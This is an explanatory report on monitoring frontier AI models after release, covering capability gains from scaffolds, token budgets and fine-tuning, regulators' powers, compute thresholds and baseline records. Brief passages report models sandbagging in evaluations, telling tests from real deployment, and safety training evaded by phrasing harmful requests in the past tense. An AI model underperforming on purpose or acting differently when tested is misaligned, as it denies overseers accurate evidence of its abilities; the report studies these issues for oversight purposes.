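# Monitoring what frontier AI models can do after release, and how regulators can keep up

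## What can be learned about a model after its release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and assessing information about an AI model after its developer releases it. It matters most for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, including those behind the leading chatbots. Developers test these models before release and record what they can do, but the record goes out of date as developers update the models, other companies build software around them, and testers get better at testing. Some users will also try things that no tester tried. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

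What is learned about a model after its release matters for public safety because developers choose safeguards based on what they believe the model can do. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those decisions were based on capability information, which is evidence about what a model can do rather than how people use it or what harm it has done. If that evidence changes after release, someone has to notice, because the decision about safeguards may need to change too.

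### The model and the system around it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful output. People almost always use models as part of a larger system. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

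Some parts of a system limit what the model can do. For example, a filter that blocks harmful requests makes the product safer than the model alone. Other parts extend what the model can do. The most important is the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Manus, a popular AI agent, can search the web, write software and make online purchases because a scaffold connects a general-purpose model to the necessary tools.

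What a model can do depends on the system around it. Testing the finished product with its filters on will probably understate what the model could do in a system without them. A test of the bare model without tools will also understate its abilities, because tools would let it do more.

The distinction between a model and a system also has legal consequences, since a company can argue that the rules for one apply only to the other. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, a US company whose facial recognition system was trained on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral tool because it was separate from the company's database of face data. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper acknowledges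 that these outcomes differed mostly because privacy laws differ, so the case is weak evidence that Clearview's argument succeeds.

Frontier models make the problem harder because one company's model is often built into another company's product. If the combination can do something that neither company tested, it is unclear which company the finding belongs to. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no standardised way to list which parts of such a product depend on each other, or who is responsible for the points where they connect.

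### What release means

Release covers a range of arrangements, and they differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps.

With interface access, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer can still update the filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Staged access is a more cautious form of interface access, in which the developer starts with a limited group of users and adds more as it learns more about the model.

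Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Its safeguards are also relatively easy to remove, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Releasing models this way has benefits, including cheaper access and more independent research. But if someone discovers a problem after release, the developer can do little except warn people. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that lag holds, an ability found in a closed model today is likely to exist in an open-weight model within a year.

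### What a test before release can establish

Success in a test is stronger evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it can't. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software, and the answer was not in its training data, it can find such attacks. If it fails, the tester has learned only that this model failed with these prompts, tools and computing budget. The effort to bring out the best a model can do is called elicitation, and a result is hard to interpret without an account of the elicitation behind it. A careful tester therefore records the test conditions along with the results, as a baseline for comparing later findings.

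The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several reasons why even careful tests mislead. Many benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks) do not measure the skill they are meant to, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores also do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. No set of tests covers every way a model can fail. For example, researchers got around some models' safety training simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

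Tests of a model's abilities can err in either direction. They often overstate how useful a model will be at work, because real tasks are messier than test tasks. They can also understate what it could do for a determined attacker, and in experiments, models have performed below their ability during evaluation, a pattern known as sandbagging. Models also distinguish tests from real deployment more often than they used to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore makes it a research priority to build evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Until such evaluations exist, a regulator cannot apply a standard correction to a developer's scores.

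Time also limits testing before release. GPT-4 was evaluated for six months, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), whereas a new medicine or aircraft design can be evaluated for several years. The paper recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny for frontier models. More time would help, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses for testers to work through.

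### Four sources of new information

New capability information comes from four sources. They are worth keeping apart because different people can act on each.

**The developer changes the model.** Developers keep training released models on new data and connect them to databases of recent facts, which is far cheaper than repeating the main training run. A change made for one purpose can have other effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which language models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so the usual scores would not have revealed the side effect. This was an experiment rather than a commercial update, and it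 concerned reliability more than ability, but developers commonly adjust a model's tone.

Other people can make a model more capable after its release, even if the developer does nothing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that performed much better once it had a few simple tools, such as a calculator and a search engine, and a handful of worked examples. Customers can also fine-tune a model on their own data. These methods are called post-training enhancements, and they raise a trained model's performance without repeating its main training run. Researchers have begun to measure how large the gains can be. The developer can see some of this activity when it runs through an API, but may see none if the model's weights are open.

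Testers can learn more about a released model by finding better ways to measure it. Users found, for example, that language models solved more problems when asked to reason step by step. The models hadn't changed, so they already had this ability at release and earlier tests had missed it. Developers now train models to reason this way without being asked, but test methods matter even more than before, because a good share of recent progress comes from letting models use more inference compute, the computing a model uses while working on a task. A model can therefore score low when a tester gives it little compute, even if it would do well with more.

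The line between better testing and outside additions is blurry, because the same scaffold counts as elicitation in a laboratory and as an addition in a product. A useful test is whether a competent tester could have brought out the ability on release day with what existed then. If so, the baseline was wrong from the start, and the developer should explain its testing. If not, the baseline was sound at release but is now out of date.

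**Real use reveals properties that nobody tested for.** Years after GPT-3's release, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. This was a harmless weakness rather than a skill, but it shows that a property of a widely used model can stay hidden for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more consequential case from medicine, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that a company discovers some of what a model can do only after a million people have it.

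When users report that a released model can do something new, the cause is usually unclear. Suppose users start posting that a year-old model now writes working malware. The developer may have updated it last week, someone may have published a new scaffold, or the model may always have been able to do this. An authority has to find out which explanation is right before it knows whom to contact, and it may not be able to without a baseline measurement of the model's earlier capabilities.

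### The 2023 proposal

That same paper by Anderljung and colleagues was the most influential early proposal that developers should have a duty to keep monitoring their models after release. Its authors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the proposed rules would bind. A sceptic could see this as an industry drafting its own regulation, and the paper lists regulatory capture and the concentration of power among the dangers of its approach.

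The argument starts from three problems. One, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and escape notice, during development or after release. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear suddenly. The paper acknowledges that other researchers dispute that the skills appear suddenly. The case for monitoring holds either way, because nobody can test every task a general-purpose model might perform.

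The "deployment safety problem" is that safeguards do not stay effective. Users keep finding ways around them, and a developer cannot design a safeguard specifically for an ability it does not know about. The "proliferation problem" is that capabilities spread. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but running one is comparatively cheap, and models leak. In 2023 users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within about a week of its announcement, violating the terms on which Meta had shared them. Copying has become easier since. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples of a stronger model's output.

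From these problems Anderljung and colleagues derived a set of safety standards, one of which was that developers should monitor and respond to new information about a model's capabilities. In practice a developer would:

- repeat a lightweight risk assessment at regular intervals, for example every three months, taking account of new enhancement techniques;
- repeat it before any large update;
- set up channels for reporting incidents;
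- change the safeguards promptly if the model's risk level changes;
- keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice.

In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 97% agreed that leading developers should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. They agreed on the principle, but the paper's proposal is short on detail. The paper acknowledges that "large update" needs a more precise definition. It also suggests that a model with no known severe risks but notable uncertainty might be cleared after a monitoring period of, say, 12 months. This is in tension with the other 2023 paper by the same lead author, which warns that a model that looks harmless at first might prove dangerous years later as users discover new capabilities. A fixed period makes sense for limiting costs, but it is hard to see why a model's abilities would stop changing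 when the period ends.

Developers have not clearly filled the gap on their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for its mechanism for incorporating newly discovered risks after deployment. The company had committed to reviewing its list of risk areas at least once a year but had not described how discovering a new risk would trigger a new analysis.

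Parts of the proposal have since become law. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Both laws therefore apply to models already on the market, although California requires a report after an incident, not after a new test result.

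### Who can compel and who can only ask

Four public bodies do most of the official monitoring of these models in the EU, the UK and the US, and their powers are very unequal.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the body that can compel providers to cooperate. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a model's provider, and *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence, with evaluation available if the documents prove insufficient. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), they took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the power to require corrective measures and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

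The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory right to demand access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot compel developers to take part. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires developers to file, but it cannot order a test of a model. The state's attorney general enforces SB 53 in court.

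## How much a released model's measured abilities can rise

The case for continuous monitoring rests on the factual claim that a released model's measured abilities can rise enough to change a decision about it. The direct test would be to measure a model at release and again a year later. Researchers have mostly used a quicker method, keeping the model fixed and measuring how much its score moves when they change its tools, token budget or scaffold. This shows how much a later tester or user could find that the first tester missed.

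### Compute-equivalent gain

An early attempt to put a size on these improvements came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a reading test may be very different achievements, so they converted each gain into the training compute that would have produced it. Take a model whose training used an amount of compute C. Let C′ be the amount that training would have needed for the plain model to score as well as the enhanced one. Then

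compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A value of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Toolformer shows how the calculation works. It is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute that had gone into the original training. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and training Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so on those tests

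C′ / C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

This is a lower bound because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, and matching it would have been enough for a value of 20. The gain depended heavily on the task. On question-answering tests, Toolformer outperformed a model trained with about seven times as much compute, which gives a value above 7. On translation, the value was about 1, meaning no gain, even though Toolformer could use a translation tool.

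Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some enhancements took few resources to build but many to run. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with a scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with only a few worked examples, but LATS used about 80 times the usual inference compute.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are rough. They ran no experiments and took their data from other papers. Toolformer is one of two cases in which they had to compare models from different families, so differences in design or training data may explain part of its lead. Some of the large models in their comparisons had seen too little training data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is and inflated the estimated gain. When they recalculated the benefit of step-by-step reasoning with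 newer models, it was much smaller. People who publish a new technique also tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well.

The paper argues that the estimates are informative in aggregate even if each one is noisy. This is only partly convincing, because averaging does not remove an error that many of the estimates share. However, many of them are lower bounds, which pushes the average towards understating the gains.

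The figures describe models from around 2020 to 2023. Tool use and step-by-step reasoning were later enhancements then but are now usually part of the baseline, so Toolformer's gain of 20 doesn't indicate how much a current model could gain. The point about cost is less dated. Many people who could never afford a training run could afford an enhancement that costs a thousandth as much.

For this reason the paper recommended treating a measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound. It suggested a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures should start at a level of ability below the one that would cause concern. It added that the buffer could be smaller if developers monitored how the model's abilities changed in use.

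### Larger token budgets

The most careful recent evidence comes from a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a low score is due to the model and how much is due to the tester stopping too early. The study covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, although not every model was tested on every benchmark.

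The main experiment used six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. The researchers gave them three things that many evaluations withhold:

- a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens for each attempt at a task;
- automatic summaries of earlier work, so that an attempt could outgrow the model's working memory;
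- permission to submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved. It made five attempts at every task under each condition.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → study's budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
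| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 14.2 |

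The two columns of gains overlap, so they cannot be added. On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the margins are almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. A larger budget can clearly raise scores a lot on these tests, but the averages poorly predict how much any particular model will gain.

The two results of 0.3 points have different explanations. Published evaluations on SWE-Bench Pro already use from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, and the study measured the gain from the top of that range. A tester at the bottom of the range would presumably miss a larger gain. On HealthBench the usual budget is tiny, but all six models had levelled off within it, so more tokens did not help, at least with this scaffold and this scoring method.

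Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, but an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points for models that were told whether their answers were right and 9.3 for models that weren't. Few real users have an answer key for expert questions. But programmers can run their code to see whether it works, and someone attacking a computer system gets much the same feedback from the target.

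The study also reused data from two hacking benchmarks, collected by a very similar method. It counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. The first benchmark has 71 exercises in which the model must find a hidden string by exploiting a flaw, and all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The second is a single long simulated attack with 32 steps, and three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. So the study did not establish how high scores can go on the tests that bear most directly on public safety.

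### Why a fixed budget may hide more of a newer model's ability

Suppose a test gives two models one million tokens each, and both solve 40% of the problems. The older model could not solve any more with more tokens, but the newer one is still making progress on the hard problems and would reach 60% with ten million, a difference the test does not measure.

McFadyen and colleagues found signs of this pattern. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. The researchers also looked at which tasks each model could solve in at least two separate attempts. Newer models solved more such tasks on all six benchmarks analysed, and solved them more consistently on five. On several benchmarks, the newly solved tasks were mostly the harder ones.

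However, on four of the six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so a small budget limits them less. It is plausible that fixed budgets understate newer models' abilities more than older models' on hard tasks that reward a long search, but this doesn't hold everywhere. The evidence also comes from only a few models made by two companies.

How a tester divides the budget also matters. Splitting it across ten shorter attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, helped newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who compensates for a tight budget by running many short attempts could therefore miss the newest models' best performance.

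Anyone willing to pay for the tokens could have obtained most of these gains on release day. By the test in the previous section, they mainly reflect errors in the baseline rather than new abilities.

### Changing the scaffold

Scaffold comparisons give a much wider range of estimates. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks that involve web search, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a basic loop that alternates between thinking and acting, and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points on the same tasks.

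The 28-point gap needs some discounting. It leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those count as failures. The basic loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which shared the same set. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gets nearly the same benefit from each of those two, so the tools may explain a good part of the gap. Results from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 are cleaner evidence that structure matters by itself. On the easier tasks, it scored 22.6% in a scaffold that made it write a full plan before acting, well below its score with the same tools in the planner-actor-reviewer design.

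On the harder tasks, Opus gained the most of the three Anthropic models, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffold.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, while six leading models in the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. On a smaller coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for software work and 34% in a general one. Many of the paper's figures come from vendors and leaderboards, so the scaffold may not be the only thing that differed between the runs being compared.

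Other researchers have found much smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, each in three scaffold settings. Changing the scaffold never moved the best-of-three score by more than 0.035, and it didn't change the models' ranking. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tried three open-source scaffolds on investment-banking work and found a "relatively modest" effect on quality but a substantial one on running time.

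These findings may differ because the gap between scaffolds depends mostly on how bad the worst one is. The small effects come from comparing well-developed products that do similar things, while some of the largest come from putting a model in a scaffold that suits the task poorly. Figures that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected from several sources fit this explanation. The older GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% on a coding benchmark depending on the scaffold, whereas Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6% across a later set of scaffolds. If this explanation is right, measuring a model's baseline with a good scaffold leaves less room for its measured abilities to rise later.

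Some of the reported differences may also be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when only the scaffold changed. That is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could shift the result of a single trial by about two tasks.

Changing the scaffold seems to affect models' rankings less than their scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds in which the order of the models stayed stable while predictions of their scores got worse. This is awkward for regulators, who need to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold more than how it ranks.

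As other models improve, they can also build better scaffolds for a released model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and to refine their designs using a small sample of test questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91 on four benchmarks about what people believe and intend, with no further training. Much of the improvement came from ordinary program code that took over reasoning the small model did badly. On one benchmark, fixed rules could do essentially all the reasoning. The system became more capable, but crediting the whole gain to the model would be misleading.

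### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out without instructions. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The model did not change between the two runs, so the scores show how much a result can depend on the test setup. They are not evidence of growth over time.

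The harnesses differ mainly in what they carry over from earlier steps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its extended reasoning switched off.

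Many reports misleadingly presented the difference between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as progress between models, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage made the same mistake.

Sol is a closer example of a rise after release. The model was already public on 29 July, when OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings let the model keep its reasoning between steps and summarise older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores as 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run. The second score is nearly five times the first, so OpenAI's claim that scores "tripled" probably refers to a different starting score.

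François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any paying customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This distinction also helps in judging safety evidence. If a model scores higher with settings that customers could already use, the official score understated what the released product could do. A higher score from a harness made for one puzzle format is much weaker evidence of what the model can do elsewhere.

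Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The higher figure is the vendor's own, and without an outside check on how the harness works, it is weak evidence about the model.

### The objection that new models matter more

Even so, the ARC-AGI-3 scores give some support to the view that regulators should spend their time on new models. In the Standard harness, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score by about 55 points. Changing the settings raised Sol's score by about 31 points, a figure that depends on OpenAI's own run. The UK study also found that newer models solved more tasks than older ones under the same protocol. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues does not contradict this, because it compares leading models from a similar period and does not measure how much each improved on its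 predecessor.

Most new capability probably comes from new models. But developers announce and test new models, while an older model can gain ability through someone else's scaffold without anyone telling the authority. The older model's safeguards also date from its earlier assessment. A 10-point rise may matter little if a model is far below a capability threshold, but it could take a model just under the threshold past it.

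The scaffolds that stronger models built for GPT-5.4-mini suggest that progress in new models can also raise the abilities of old ones. The extra risk is smaller than it may seem, since anyone who can use the stronger model to build a scaffold could usually give it the task directly. The risk matters more when the weaker model is much cheaper or has open weights.

### Narrow gains and untested tasks

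Another well-supported objection is that a higher benchmark score may reflect a narrow trick. Toolformer's calculator helped with arithmetic and little else, and some of the scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini turned a test of social reasoning into a set of rules. ARC Prize itself describes ARC-AGI-3 as a limited evaluation in closed environments, according to *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* on the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp.

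This criticism applies less to the gains from larger token budgets, because the UK researchers used the same general methods on every benchmark and did not tune them to any one test. Still, the gains were large in only some fields.

A narrow gain can still be dangerous in some fields. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. The system could search the web for a procedure, write the code to control the equipment and synthesise several chemicals. Such an enhancement might make a model more useful to someone producing a weapon without changing its general scores. A regulator therefore needs to know which abilities rose, which an average across many benchmarks can hide.

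The evidence is strongest for computer-based tasks with results that are easy to check. It covers programming, advanced maths, expert questions and hacking exercises, and to a lesser extent web research, office work and puzzles. Medical conversations are the clearest case in which a larger budget made almost no difference.

None of these studies measured whether a larger budget or a better scaffold helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Nor did they measure persuasion, or attacks on real organisations with active defenders. The 2026 comparisons also did not fine-tune the models, an omission that is most serious for open-weight models. The best figures on what fine-tuning adds are still those from 2023.

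## Choosing which models to watch, and how often

An authority needs a list of released models before it can monitor them. The most direct way to get one is a registry, a central database in which developers must enter each model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments set up registries for frontier models, as they already do for drugs, chemicals and nuclear material. The US Food and Drug Administration also records a unique identifier and version for each medical device so that it can track the device throughout its life.

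Under the proposal, a developer would register a model before deployment. The entry would cover who made the model, how large it is, how much computing its training and retraining used, how it scored in tests, and how the developer monitors it in use. Twice a year the developer would correct the entry or confirm that it was still accurate. Registration would not require the government's approval, but the government could fine developers who failed to register. Business customers would have to use only registered models.

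McKernon and colleagues surveyed existing registries and found none that gave governments much insight into capability. China requires providers of some algorithms to file basic details and a self-assessment within 10 days of publication. The EU's register of high-risk AI systems, such as those for education or law enforcement, works mainly as a contact directory. For general-purpose models, Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of those with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

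The 2024 proposal would leave out some models that matter for post-deployment monitoring. It set the entry threshold just above the most capable models of the time so that developers would not have to register old ones. Models already in use would stay outside the registry even if someone found a way to make them far more capable. The proposal would also let developers group similar models into a family and maintain information only for the most capable members. This reduces paperwork, but a cheaper member of the family may have weaker safeguards or open weights. An authority that follows released models would do better to keep a short entry for every version still in use.

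### Compute thresholds

Laws mostly select models for oversight by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the resulting duties took effect on 2 August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as did a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the EU threshold but below California's.

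Training compute has practical advantages as a filter. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that regulators can track it because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy. It also roughly predicts what a model will be able to do, and filtering by it limits the burden to a few well-resourced companies. Developers know how much compute a model used before anyone has tested it.

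However, the training compute of a finished model stays the same while its measured abilities can rise. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the EU threshold. Someone then finds an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one task. On that task, the model now performs like one trained with

5 × (4 × 10²⁴) = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is twice the EU threshold, but the training compute counted under the law barely changes. A scaffold adds nothing to it, and fine-tuning that uses 1% as much compute as the original training raises the total only to 4.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

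The example shows that a compute threshold doesn't limit what models below it can do. Any gain above 2.5 would take this model past the EU threshold on the task in question, and a gain above 25 would take it past California's. But the enhancement doesn't make the model as capable overall as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, because it may not help on other tasks. The larger model can usually use the enhancement too, in which case the smaller one has caught up only with what the larger one could do at release.

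An authority can use estimates of these gains to decide how far below the EU threshold to look. If it expects gains of up to a factor of 5, it should watch models trained with more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations, one fifth of the threshold. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates are dated and vary widely between tasks.

The AI Act can also cover a model below the threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission can decide that a model has high-impact capabilities whatever its training compute, so it can act on new information about a model already on the market. California's definition uses only computing power. Caputo expects the EU threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has limited resources and the threshold gives it a clear cutoff. He also warns that measuring training compute may miss gains from letting a model reason for longer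 when it answers.

Compute thresholds also miss some specialised models. McKernon and colleagues warn that a system for a high-risk field such as biotechnology can be very dangerous without crossing any general threshold. Anderljung and colleagues presented compute in 2023 as a way to start a watch list, and it is a reasonable one. But an authority also needs to be able to add a model because of what it can do.

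### The baseline record

The authority needs a baseline score for each model on the list, with a record of the test conditions. It can compare later scores with the baseline only if the conditions match or it knows how they differed.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | The developer may have updated the model under the same name |
| Scaffold and tools, with their versions | A better scaffold can look like a better model |
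| Token budget | The first test may have stopped while the model was still making progress |
| Number of attempts, and how they count towards the score | Extra attempts can raise the score of an unchanged model |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like inability, and a way around the safeguards can look like a new ability |

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report a score of about 40%. A tester who allows five, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, will report about 92%, because the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The difference is usually smaller on real benchmarks, which mix easy tasks with ones the model almost never solves. But a regulator who saw only the two scores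 could mistake the difference for a big rise in ability.

A complete baseline needs separate entries for a model's safeguards and its abilities, because some tests measure the safeguards rather than the abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If that rate later rises, users may have found a way around the safeguards even though the model knows no more than before. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, commit to testing versions of their models with refusals largely removed.

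Seven of the 12 companies commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities in their tests. OpenAI, for example, promises to use the best scaffolds available at the time. This improves the baseline, but "best available" will mean little a year later unless the record names the scaffold.

The record should also list what the testers left out. Anthropic's (2026) public history of its safety policy includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low. Its internal report disclosed the omissions, so anyone with access to it could tell whether a higher score later came from filling those gaps.

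Some developers judge a model by comparing it with another developer's. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its own model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. This saves work, but if the outside model turns out to be more capable than its tests suggested, G42 would have to revisit every judgement that relied on it.

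It also helps to record why the developer considered the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, commits it to documenting foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Suppose a developer released a model partly because the model could not complete one essential step of a cyberattack. Evidence that it can now complete that step is directly relevant to the release decision, while a 10-point rise on a general benchmark might not be.

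### Calendar reviews and event triggers

Nobody knows in advance when a baseline will go out of date, so an authority or developer needs a rule for when to check it. One option is a calendar review, which takes place at fixed intervals. Another is an event trigger, which requires a reassessment after an event such as a major update.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers reassess models both on set dates and after certain events. They also wanted developers to watch what customers built through their APIs and to follow research on new enhancement techniques. Since then, developers' policies have differed widely in how much weight they give to dates and to events.

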